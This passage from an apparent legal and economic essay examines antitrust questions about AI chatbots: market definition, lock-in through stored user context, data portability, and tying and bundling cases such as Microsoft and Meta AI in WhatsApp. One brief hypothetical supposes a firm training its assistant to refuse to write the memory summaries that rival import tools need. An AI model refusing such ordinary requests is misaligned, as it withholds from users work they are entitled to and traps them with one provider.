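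The tests are also weaker evidence about specialist software than about workers. A model that falls short of an Epoch employee might still be better than a basic charting program, or worse than a good one. To decide whether specialist products belong in a chatbot market, an economist would have to compare them directly with a chatbot and find out which ones users would switch to if the chatbot cost slightly more.

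### When substitutes change during the case

Judge Mehta's ruling against Google in August 2024 is probably the best precedent for X Corp. and xAI. Google argued that it competed with specialist sites, because shoppers search on Amazon and travelers on Expedia. Mehta excluded those sites from the market because each covers its own subject, whereas people can ask a general search engine about anything and use it to reach the rest of the web. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, he relied on several of the practical signs from *Brown Shoe* and found monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with its results.

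So at least one court has accepted that breadth can put a general product in a different market from specialized ones. But general search had been familiar for more than two decades, and Google had handled close to 90% of US queries for years. Chatbots are much newer, and people are still discovering what to use them for.

Generative AI had little effect on how Mehta defined the market in 2024, but a large effect on the remedy he chose a year later. He wrote that it had "changed the course of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). Chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google search, but he thought they might become serious rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes how he rejected the government's proposals to make Google sell its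 Chrome browser and possibly its Android operating system, and instead limited its conduct, including by banning exclusive contracts. The ban covers Google's Gemini chatbot as well as its search engine.

AI was only part of Mehta's reason for refusing to break up Google. He also thought the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. He still considered Google "the dominant firm in the relevant product markets". The *Memorandum Opinion* accompanying his final judgment in December 2025 referred to the same two markets as before. The judgment set up a six-year framework, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

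Mehta therefore kept chatbots out of the market but considered them when designing the remedy. This is a sensible way to treat a product that may become a substitute but isn't one yet. If market definition alone had decided whether chatbots counted, he would have had to either ignore them or exaggerate how much they already limited Google's power.

His findings help both sides in Texas. He called generative AI "highly competitive", according to the California Lawyers Association's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*, which counts against the claim that OpenAI has a monopoly. However, he was assessing whether chatbots threatened Google, not whether rival chatbots limited OpenAI. He also thought that chatbots might replace search, but search may still be unable to replace chatbots. The Texas jury does not have to follow him on either point.

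A market can change before a case reaches trial, as it did in *FTC v. Meta*. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It alleged a market for personal social networking, meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. That market excluded TikTok and YouTube, and Meta's main rival in it was Snapchat. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

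By then, Meta's own services had changed. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Most of the rest went to videos and other posts from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered. When researchers paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, many spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Use of those two services also rose when Facebook and Instagram went offline in 2021. Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market and found that Meta did not have a monopoly in it. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

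Outages are useful evidence for free products because they show where people go when a product is unavailable. Economists could check whether users turned to other chatbots, to search engines or to nothing during ChatGPT's past outages. But an outage takes away the whole product for a few hours. Someone who searches Google while ChatGPT is down might keep using ChatGPT if it became only slightly worse, so outages can make a market look wider than it is.

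Boasberg also required the FTC to show that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, because the agency wanted an order against current or imminent violations. An AI firm that loses users during years of litigation could likewise argue that it no longer has monopoly power if an agency or a rival seeks to change the firm's future conduct. That defense would help less against a claim for past losses. X Corp. and xAI want damages as well as an order, so a jury could award them money if it found that OpenAI had illegally maintained a monopoly in 2025, even if the monopoly had ended before trial.

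## Whether what an AI knows about its users gives its owner lasting power

A large market share gives an AI firm lasting power only if rivals cannot win its customers away, so X Corp. and xAI also have to prove barriers to entry. Some writers expect context, meaning what an AI knows about its users, to become the main barrier, because even an equally capable rival starts without it.

### How context builds up

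In *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warn that people will stay with the AI company that holds memories about them, even if another offers a better product. In their example, someone asks an assistant how to treat a young daughter's cold, and the assistant stores the fact that the user has a child. When the same person later asks what to do in Nashville, it suggests the zoo instead of the downtown bars.

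The user then connects email, a calendar and files. A business may also build the assistant into how it answers complaints or approves invoices. Each connection can help with several tasks. A calendar, for example, is useful for both booking travel and planning a software release. The AI firm also draws conclusions about the user, such as how much detail they like in an answer. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, call these conclusions an inferred profile, which the user never wrote down and may never see.

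A customer who switches AI assistants has to reconnect accounts, rebuild workflows and correct the new assistant's mistakes. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that leaving can be emotionally hard for people who have confided in an assistant. It offers this as a proposition for researchers to test.

This kind of lock-in differs from a network effect, though *The Memory Wars* (2025) treats it as one. With a network effect, a product gets better for everyone as more people use it. Search engines, for example, improve even for first-time users. Context improves an assistant only for the user or business it concerns. Someone choosing a first assistant gains nothing from what it remembers about other users, so rivals can compete for that person on equal terms.

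Context therefore helps a firm keep its existing customers, but it protects the firm less while many people have yet to choose an assistant. If the firm also trains its models on users' conversations, it can improve its service to new users too. To find out which effect matters more, an economist could compare how well two systems serve a new user, and then how much better each serves a long-time user.

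### What it costs to leave

Suppose a user relies on one assistant for coding, email, travel, research and bookkeeping, and all the alternatives cost the same. The assistant's context about the user adds $2 a month of value in each of the five tasks. A specialist coding tool is $1 a month better at coding but lacks that context, so switching to it for coding would leave the user $1 a month worse off. A rival general assistant starts $2 behind in every task, so it has to be $10 a month better overall to make up the difference.

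If the user can take 80% of the context along, the user loses only 40 cents of each $2, so the coding tool wins by 60 cents. The rival assistant then needs to be only $2 better in total across the five tasks.

The $10 gap would also shrink as the new assistant learns. If it catches up steadily over four months, the user is $5 a month worse off on average, or $20 in total. A user who looks a year ahead would pay the old firm up to about $1.67 a month extra to avoid that loss. On a $20 subscription, that is about 8% more, above the 5% increase that the hypothetical monopolist test usually assumes. If 80% of the context moves, the loss falls to $4 and the possible increase to 33 cents a month, or less than 2%. The firm would also lose new customers by charging more, unless it gave them a discount.

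Breadth does not make switching harder in this example, because the rival starts $2 behind in each task whether there are five tasks or one. It would if context from one task helped with another. If half of the $2 in coding came from the user's email and research, a coding tool could eventually rebuild the other half, but as long as it did only coding, it would still lack $1 of context, and its better code would make up just enough for a tie.

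### Do people leave?

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to know its users well. In late 2024, it wrote an internal document, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", in which it planned a "super-assistant" that "knows you, understands what you care about", in a passage quoted by Futurism. The document became public through the government's search case against Google, according to 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* describes the goal as a personalized gateway to the internet that would also act on users' behalf.

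A plaintiff could use the document to show that OpenAI considered context central to its product. It is weaker evidence of a plan to trap users, because an assistant works better when it knows its user. The public version is also heavily redacted.

The number of people who use several assistants depends on what counts as use. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. The figures for all seven chatbots listed add up to 116%. About half of adults used any chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average user had used a little over two of them at least occasionally.

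Regular use is much more concentrated. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted an app only if a person opened it at least five times in a month. By that measure, 86% of American users used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, had put the share using at least two at about 20%, but counted an app if a person opened it even once. Both counts miss the second chatbot when someone uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work.

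Many enthusiasts, by contrast, use more than one assistant. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed active users in late 2025 and found that 82.4% of 170 had used at least two in the previous six months. They concluded that switching costs were negligible. But they recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and trying a second assistant is much easier than giving up the first. They also found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor, so habit may keep users from switching even without stored memories.

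Apptopia also measured what happened when people downloaded a second chatbot. In three of the four combinations it studied, they kept using the new app but spent even more time in the old one. But when ChatGPT users downloaded Claude, their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5% over the next 30 days. Apptopia says most people use only one app because the products are so similar that few need a second. If that is right, using one assistant is weak evidence of lock-in, because people who have no reason to leave and people who can't leave look the same in these figures.

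Changes in market share look like better evidence that users can leave. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of web visits to seven leading chatbots falling from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovering to 56.6% in October. Claude's share rose from 1.4% to 11.7% over the whole period.

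ChatGPT's traffic hardly changed, with 6.17 billion web visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion in October 2026. Total visits to the seven chatbots rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion over the same period, so all the growth went to its rivals. Switching costs would produce this pattern, because rivals could compete for new use while most existing users stayed where they were. But visits do not identify people, so the total could also have stayed steady because many users left and as many arrived.

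Another estimate, by the firm Graphite, shows ChatGPT losing hardly any of its dominance. ChatGPT had more than 81% of combined web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Counting sessions gives extra weight to people who open an app many times a day, who probably have the most context to lose.

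Some users do leave when they have a strong enough reason. The Nation's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose measurably after OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. It also cites the data company Sensor Tower's finding that people are increasingly willing to switch assistants.

Software developers switch even more readily. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets them send requests to many companies' models. From May to September 2025, about 80% of its traffic went to proprietary models, even though open-weight ones were far cheaper and reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, proprietary models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Developers usually keep the context in their own applications,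 so they don't lose it when they change models. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) predicts that large companies that have tested and approved a model for their own systems will move more slowly.

### What users can take with them

In March 2026 Google introduced a tool for bringing memories and chats from other assistants into Gemini. In the announcement, *Make the switch*, Google product manager Sanglaji (2026) acknowledges that starting over with a new assistant "can feel daunting". Gemini supplies a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which then writes a summary of what it knows about the user. The user pastes that summary into Gemini. Users can also download their old chats and upload them to Gemini as a file. Anthropic's Claude has an import tool that uses the same copy-and-paste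 method (Tom's Guide, *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*).

This method depends on the old assistant writing a full and accurate summary, and it does not reconnect accounts or rebuild workflows. Google's tool also excludes work and school accounts, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Those accounts often hold the context that is hardest to replace. The 80% in the example may therefore be realistic for a person's tastes and family details, but is probably too high for a company that has built its complaints department around an assistant.

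At launch, the tool was also unavailable in the European Union, where people have a legal right to move their data. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask a company for the personal data they provided, in a form a computer can read, and pass it to another company. EU data protection authorities interpret this right as covering records of what the person did but not the conclusions the company drew from them. A person could therefore move their chats but not most of the profile the company had inferred. The right belongs only to individuals, so a business could not use it to recover its workflows.

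In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that data portability rights still serve the companies that hold data better than the people it describes. They propose letting people gather their data in their own secure space and run AI applications there. An assistant would then use the data without keeping it, and switching to another assistant would be much easier. One of the four authors, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, which works on personal data tools.

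Exporting data is also tedious. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) notes that services such as Google Takeout require several steps and produce large files in mixed formats, with no guidance on how to use them. It regards these as temporary engineering problems. AI can now interpret messy files that most people could not have used a few years ago. But the paper warns that someone who uploads exports from many services gives one AI firm a fuller picture of them than any of those services had. Portability can therefore help users leave a shopping site or social network while making them more dependent on an assistant.

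Open connection protocols address a different part of the problem by letting users who change assistants reconnect the same files and accounts fairly easily. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a free set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside services such as Google Drive or GitHub, where developers store code. Linking ten assistants to 100 services would take 1,000 separate connections without a common standard, but only 110 implementations if each assistant and service supports the same protocol. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their data, by July 2025, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol.

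The protocol cannot retrieve data that a service withholds. Moure and colleagues point out that Slack, the workplace messaging service, had restricted outside access to its data, and that OpenAI did not let other developers retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories even with the user's consent. They want large platforms and AI firms to give licensed developers free access to such data, as EU law already requires of banks. Bank records are much more uniform than memories, so regulators would first have to decide which context belongs to the user. Open standards also may not be enough to keep a market competitive. Email and the web run on open protocols, and Google still leads in email and browsers.

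### Power over existing customers

The main US precedent on locked-in customers is a case against Kodak, which sold copiers and microfilm equipment, along with parts and repairs. Independent companies also repaired Kodak machines, and 18 of them sued after Kodak restricted their supply of parts. Kodak faced plenty of competition in selling machines, so it argued that it could not have market power over parts and repairs, because high repair bills would drive buyers to other brands.

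In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat it as a rule of law that competition in machines protects people who already own one, and let the case go to trial. It gave two reasons why competition might not protect them. Buyers may find it too difficult to work out in advance what a machine will cost over its lifetime, including repairs. And once they own a machine, they may put up with expensive repairs rather than buy another. Large, well-informed buyers would not necessarily protect the rest, since Kodak might be able to charge the two groups differently. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that nearly every maker of equipment with its own special parts has this kind of power.

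Later courts have made such cases hard to win. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the maker of *Fortnite* argued that iPhone app distribution was its own market because iPhone owners could not easily switch. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. According to the American Antitrust Institute, a plaintiff who alleges a market limited to one company's product must now show that customers did not generally know of the restrictions when they bought it, and must provide evidence of the size of switching costs. Epic did neither. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the court did accept that a company can have power over locked-in customers without changing its rules after they buy. An article in the National Law Review argues that the court misread *Kodak*, where high switching costs and poor information were enough to show power but were not requirements.

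Epic did better against Google, persuading a jury to accept a market for distributing apps on Android phones, which many companies make. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* and found that the trial judge did not have to instruct the jury on single-brand markets. A plaintiff suing an AI firm might likewise do better to allege a market for all chatbots, with context as a barrier to entry, than to claim that one firm's users are a market by themselves.

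*Kodak* also involved two products, a machine and its repair, whereas a user whose subscription price rises has bought only one, the assistant. The precedent would fit better if an AI firm let other companies' tools work inside its assistant, waited until customers depended on them, and then shut those tools out in favor of its own.

Whether users knew about the lock-in when they signed up depends partly on when they joined. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI was still introducing long-term memory in early 2025, so its first users could hardly have considered what they would lose by leaving that memory behind. People who join now have a weaker claim, because AI firms advertise both memory and the tools for moving it. Still, someone may know that an assistant remembers things without knowing how hard it would be to leave in three years, much as Kodak's customers had trouble predicting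 their repair bills. A large business has less excuse, since it can negotiate export terms before it signs.

The AI firm probably has the best evidence of how large the switching costs are. It can see whether people with long histories cancel less often than newer users after a price rise, although longtime users may cancel less because they like the product more. A plaintiff could also pay a group of users to change assistants for two months and see how many went back.

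Learning customers' preferences improves a product, so a plaintiff who proved lock-in would still need to show exclusionary conduct. For example, an AI firm might train its assistant to refuse to write the summaries that import tools need, or end chat exports once a rival became popular. The firm would probably cite privacy, and even Skrmetti and Frazier accept that a company may have good reason to keep data from an untrustworthy recipient. Under the strict US test for refusals to deal, a believable privacy reason could be enough for the firm to win, though the reason would be less believable if the firm still encouraged users to import their data from other services.

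## When adding AI features becomes unlawful tying or bundling

An AI firm can also keep its users by giving them a competing feature before they look for one elsewhere. Suppose a small company sells a $10-a-month app that takes meeting notes, and a popular AI assistant then adds the same feature at no extra charge. Many people who pay for both will cancel the app, even if its notes are slightly better. They save $10 a month, and the company may go out of business.

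Antitrust law usually treats a new feature as ordinary competition. Adding one can amount to tying if the firm has market power over the product it already sells and uses that power to make buyers take something they might have bought from someone else.

### Two products or one?

To prove tying under US law, a plaintiff must show that the firm sells two separate products and won't supply the first (the tying product) without the second (the tied product). The firm must have market power over the tying product, and the arrangement must affect a substantial amount of business in the tied product. A court can then usually condemn the tie under a per se rule, without a full study of its effects.

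The Supreme Court explained how to tell two products from one in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had given one group of anesthesiologists the exclusive right to work in its operating rooms. Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist the hospital turned away, argued that it was tying anesthesia to surgery. The hospital replied that it sold a single service. The Court held that the answer depends on "the character of the demand for the two items", not on how closely they work together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, so the Court found two products. Hyde still lost, because about 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals, which left this one with little power to force its anesthesiologists on patients.

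By this test, the assistant and its note-taking feature look like two products, because people bought note-taking apps separately before the update. But the same reasoning would apply to translation, proofreading, tutoring and every other task that someone sells a separate product for. An assistant could count as hundreds of products tied together, even though the AI firm trained one model and charges one price.

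The result also depends on when a court applies the test. Companies once sold spell checkers separately from word processors, and a court at that time would have found two products. Hardly anyone buys a separate spell checker now, partly because word processors absorbed the feature, so a court today would find one product. An AI firm that adds abilities every few months will often appear to be tying separate products at first, but to be selling a single product by the time of trial.

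European law has a similar test, and *Innovation or Infringement?* (Davies, 2025) explains how it might apply to AI. Davies, a doctoral candidate at University College London and former Google engineer, lists several signs of separate products, including their technical features, their history, how the dominant firm sells them, and whether other companies specialize in only one. In a case about nail guns, for example, independent companies made nails but not guns, which helped show that nails were a separate product.

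Davies also points out that a firm can compete in two markets with a single product. Michelin sold the same kind of tire to car factories and, through dealers, to drivers who needed replacements. Davies thinks AI features will often compete in two markets too, because one feature may both proofread text and summarize the news. This matters for tying because an AI firm can tie note-taking to its general-purpose system only if note-taking is a separate product, not another use of the same one.

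Courts could distinguish between what the model can do and what the firm builds around it. A model that summarizes contracts can probably summarize meetings too, and the firm may have done nothing specific to add that ability. But if engineers design a button that joins video calls, records them and files the notes, the firm could sell that feature separately, so a court would find it easier to treat it as a second product.

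### How the US court judged Microsoft

The most important US case on adding software to a dominant product is *United States v. Microsoft Corp.*, which the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia decided in June 2001. The Department of Justice and a group of states had sued in 1998, when Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems.

What the court called the "applications barrier to entry" protected this position. People wanted an operating system with many programs, and developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, so a new operating system's shortage of programs and shortage of users would reinforce each other.

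Netscape's browser threatened that barrier even though it could not replace Windows. It ran on several operating systems, and developers could write programs that relied on the browser instead of on Windows. If enough did, those programs would work on any computer with Netscape, and buyers would have less reason to insist on Windows. Microsoft therefore had a motive to weaken Netscape even if it never made money from browsers.

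Microsoft used contracts to stop computer makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or promoting a rival during start-up. It gave internet providers such as AOL valuable placement in Windows in return for promoting Internet Explorer and largely avoiding Netscape, and it threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple favored Internet Explorer. It also changed the design of Windows, leaving Internet Explorer out of the list of programs that users could remove and mixing browser code with operating-system code, so that deleting some of the browser's files would damage Windows.

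The appeals court upheld most of the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly. It used a method that US courts still follow. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed competition. If the defendant then offers a justification, such as a better product, the plaintiff must rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Microsoft gave no adequate technical reason for the two design changes and lost on both. It did give reasons for a third, which made Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser, and the government failed to rebut them.

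An AI firm therefore can't defend every change by calling it an innovation, but it can win if it has an engineering reason that the plaintiff can't rebut. AI firms will often have such a reason. For example, an assistant that can read a user's calendar while it takes notes may be more useful than two separate products.

The trial judge had applied the per se rule and found that Microsoft illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. The appeals court treated this claim separately and sent it back for a judge to weigh the harm against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. It thought the *Jefferson Parish* test relied on past buying habits, so the test could punish the first company to combine two kinds of software for an improvement, because customers would always have bought them separately before. The court also noted that other makers of operating systems included browsers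 even though they had no monopoly to protect, which suggested that buyers benefited. It added that courts had too little experience with such software to assume that tying it usually does harm.

We don't know how the weighing would have come out, because the government dropped the tying claim a few months later. The monopolization ruling was enough for an order against Microsoft. The court hinted at the difficulty when it threw out a separate finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers. The government had never properly defined a browser market, and proving that Microsoft was gaining a new monopoly was much harder than proving it had protected its old one.

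The court limited its approach to tying to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the same approach in *Epic v. Apple* in 2023. An AI assistant may or may not qualify as such a platform. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* describes how ChatGPT now lets people use services such as Booking.com, Canva and Spotify inside a conversation. OpenAI could therefore argue that it runs a platform too. A firm whose assistant doesn't host other companies' software would have a weaker claim to the more lenient rule, although many judges would probably still be reluctant to condemn a software feature without examining its effects.

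### How the European court judged Microsoft

In Europe the dispute was over media players. In 1999 Microsoft began building its Media Player into Windows, and people could not get Windows without it. The European Commission ruled in 2004 that this was illegal, as was Microsoft's refusal to share technical information with rivals, and fined the company €497 million for both. The EU's second-highest court, now called the General Court, upheld the decision in September 2007.

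As Davies explains, the General Court's Microsoft judgment sets four conditions for unlawful tying: the two products must be distinct, the firm must be dominant in the market for the first, customers must be unable to get the first without the second, and the practice must be capable of excluding rivals. The court rejected Microsoft's argument that nobody wanted an operating system without a media player. People may want two products together and still want to choose who makes each one, so the relevant demand is for the tied product on its own. This distinction matters for AI because few people would ask for an assistant that cannot write code, but plenty of programmers choose a coding tool separately.

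The court also addressed part of the timing problem by assessing whether the products were separate when the conduct allegedly became harmful. So an AI firm could not defend itself in Europe by arguing that its own update had since made the separate product obsolete.

The court thought it made no difference that Microsoft did not charge extra for its player or stop anyone from installing another. Windows was on nearly every personal computer, so the player was too, and companies that produced music and video had good reason to use its format. ICLE quotes the court's conclusion that other ways of distributing players could not offset this advantage. The Commission did not have to prove that rivals had already disappeared, and once it had shown that the tie could exclude them, Microsoft had to justify it.

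A dominant company that adds AI to its product therefore faces more legal risk in Europe than in the United States. But the remedy in the European Microsoft case achieved little. The Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, but Microsoft sold it at the same price as the full version, and almost nobody bought it. An order to sell an assistant without its coding or note-taking features would probably fail in the same way unless that version was cheaper.

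### Would a monopolist gain anything from tying?

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s on that a monopolist usually can't increase its profits by tying. Their reasoning, the single monopoly profit argument, is that buyers care about the total price. Suppose only one company sells office software, which is worth $50 a month to each business. Many companies sell equally good AI assistants for $20, which just covers their costs. A business will pay at most $70 for the two together, because it could buy an assistant elsewhere for $20. If the office company ties its own assistant to its software and charges $25 for it, it has to cut the software's price to $45.

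If a business values the company's assistant at $5 less than the others, it will pay only $65 for the bundle, and the company loses money by tying. On this argument, a company that ties anyway probably has a harmless reason, such as making the products work better together.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the assistant market stays competitive whatever the monopolist does. The economist Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that tying can be profitable if it leaves a rival too small to cover its fixed costs. Suppose a million people want an assistant, and 700,000 of them use the dominant office software. A rival spends $6 million a year on training models and earns $12 a year from each user after other costs, so it needs 500,000 users to break even. Before the tie, it has 600,000 and makes a profit. If everyone with the office software then takes the tied assistant, the rival can reach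 at most 300,000 people, earns at most $3.6 million and has to close. The office company can then raise the assistant's price for the 300,000 people who don't use its office software, because they have no other supplier.

Training an AI system is a large fixed cost, and a tie can take away the customers a rival needs to cover it. But a rival that sells a general-purpose system is harder to drive out than one with a single product. It can lose most office workers and still pay for training with what it earns from programmers, hospitals or other developers. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore better able to survive a tie by Microsoft or Meta than the maker of a note-taking app, which has no other market to earn from.

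The Microsoft case illustrates another exception, which the economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman later modeled. A monopolist may accept a loss on the tied product because that product could eventually weaken its monopoly in the tying one. Browsers might have weakened Windows in this way, and assistants could do the same to office software, since people who ask an assistant to write and edit their documents may care less about which program stores them. ICLE notes that established technology companies build AI into their products to keep users. This is a normal business aim, but a monopolist trying to protect its position would do the same.

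The argument also assumes that the monopolist already charges as much as buyers will pay for the first product. WhatsApp is free to the people who chat on it, so Meta does not profit by charging them. An assistant might let Meta earn more from the same users through advertising or paid services. The assistant would also gather information about them from the first day, which could keep them from switching later, when rivals offered something better.

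### When a discount has the effect of a tie

A firm can get much of the benefit of tying, without forcing anyone to buy both products, by pricing the pair so low that few people will buy one of them elsewhere.

Suppose an AI firm charges $20 a month for its assistant, $10 for its coding tool and $22 for both, which is $8 less than buying them separately. A programmer who already wants the assistant can add the coding tool for $2. A rival that makes only a coding tool would have to charge about $2 to match that offer, even if its tool were just as good and each firm's tool cost $4 a month to provide.

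The AI firm still makes money on the bundle. If the assistant costs $8 a month to provide, both products together cost $12, which leaves a profit of $10. But the firm would have made $12 by selling the assistant alone, so it gives up $2 a month on every such customer to sell a coding tool as well.

Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a discount like this is illegal. In *LePage's v. 3M* (2003), the Third Circuit considered rebates that 3M, the maker of Scotch tape, offered to large retailers. The rebates depended on how much a retailer bought across as many as six product lines, including health care and home improvement products. LePage's sold cheaper tape under stores' own brands, and hardly anything else. A store that bought its tape from LePage's could lose 3M's rebates on everything else, and LePage's sold too few other products to compensate the store. The court upheld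 a jury verdict worth more than $68 million after tripling, and did not require proof that 3M had sold anything below cost.

Critics of *LePage's* usually complain that it gives companies no way to know which discounts are safe. The decision may also protect inefficient rivals. LePage's own economist accepted that the company could not make tape as efficiently as 3M.

The Ninth Circuit chose a clearer rule in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008). Two hospital companies in Lane County, Oregon, competed to provide ordinary hospital care, but only PeaceHealth offered the most complex treatments. PeaceHealth gave insurers discounts of 35% to 40% on those treatments if they made it their only preferred hospital for everything. The court held that a judge should subtract the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition. The discount is exclusionary only if the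 remaining price is below the firm's cost of providing one more unit, which the court measured by average variable cost. The court threw out the jury's verdict against PeaceHealth because the jury had not applied this test.

For the AI firm, the effective price is $10 minus $8, or $2, which is below the $4 unit cost, so the bundle fails the test. If the bundle were priced at $24, the effective price would be $4 and the firm would be safe. At $25 it would be $5, and the firm would win under *PeaceHealth* but could still lose under *LePage's*. Even at $22, a plaintiff would have to prove the other parts of a monopolization case, including the firm's power over assistants. The Ninth Circuit's rule is likely to matter more here, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have their headquarters in states that court covers.

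A discount can fail the test and still be harmless. Suppose a student would pay up to $15 for the assistant and $9 for the coding tool. The student buys neither at separate prices but buys both for $22. The AI firm gains $10, and no rival loses a sale, because the student would not have paid a rival's usual price of $10 for a coding tool. An economist would want to know how many customers resemble the student and how many would otherwise have bought a rival's tool.

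Measuring cost is also difficult, because unit cost excludes training. Answering a light user's coding questions might cost 50 cents a month, so a price of $2 would easily pass the test, even though no new company could recover its training costs at that price. The European Commission's 2009 guidance on exclusionary conduct used a broader measure, long-run average incremental cost, which includes the fixed costs a firm takes on for a particular product. Applying that measure to AI would require dividing one model's training cost among many products, which is the problem Crane identified.

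The method also fails if the firm never sells the parts separately. Most general assistants are sold as one subscription that covers every ability. There is no price for the assistant without coding, so nobody can calculate a discount. A firm that includes a coding tool for everyone may therefore be safer from a discount claim than one that gives customers a choice, and the plaintiff would have to prove tying instead.

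### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The clearest test of these ideas for AI began in Italy. Meta added the Meta AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. Users could ignore the assistant, but they could not remove it from the screen or get WhatsApp without it. On July 30, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced an investigation under Article 102. It suspected that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to impose a second service on customers who had not asked for it. It also feared that users would come to depend on Meta AI because its answers improve as it learns about them.

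The first three conditions from the European Microsoft case seem fairly easy to meet, but the remaining one is harder. Davies considers assistants a distinct product because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral sell them separately, and some people pay for them. On the remaining condition, ICLE argues that authorities cannot presume a tie will succeed in an unsettled market, and must ask whether rivals can overcome the advantage through better products or other ways of reaching users. The small market shares of Copilot and Gemini in late 2025 partly support its doubts, but a tie can harm a smaller assistant without threatening ChatGPT.

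Meta's next change was a simpler case for the authorities. Companies can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through a business interface, and several AI developers had used it to offer chatbots there. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to forbid this for general-purpose assistants from January 15, 2026, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants that had been available there.

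This changed the legal theory, because putting Meta AI in front of every user is a possible tie, while shutting out other assistants is a refusal of access. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* connects the refusal of access to the EU's 2025 Android Auto judgment, under which a dominant company may have to keep a platform open if it built the platform for others to use. Italy widened its case in November. On December 24, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during the investigation because the harm to competition might be irreparable, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025).

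The European Commission opened its own case on December 4, 2025, and sent Meta formal objections on February 9, 2026, according to *Reaching tipping point*, a review by the law firm Hausfeld. In March, Meta let other assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April, the Commission objected that the fee was in effect another ban and extended its investigation to Italy. Meta offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

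On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission provisionally found that Meta had abused its dominance by closing infrastructure it had previously opened to others. The interim order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. It was only the second such order since the Commission gained this power in 2004.

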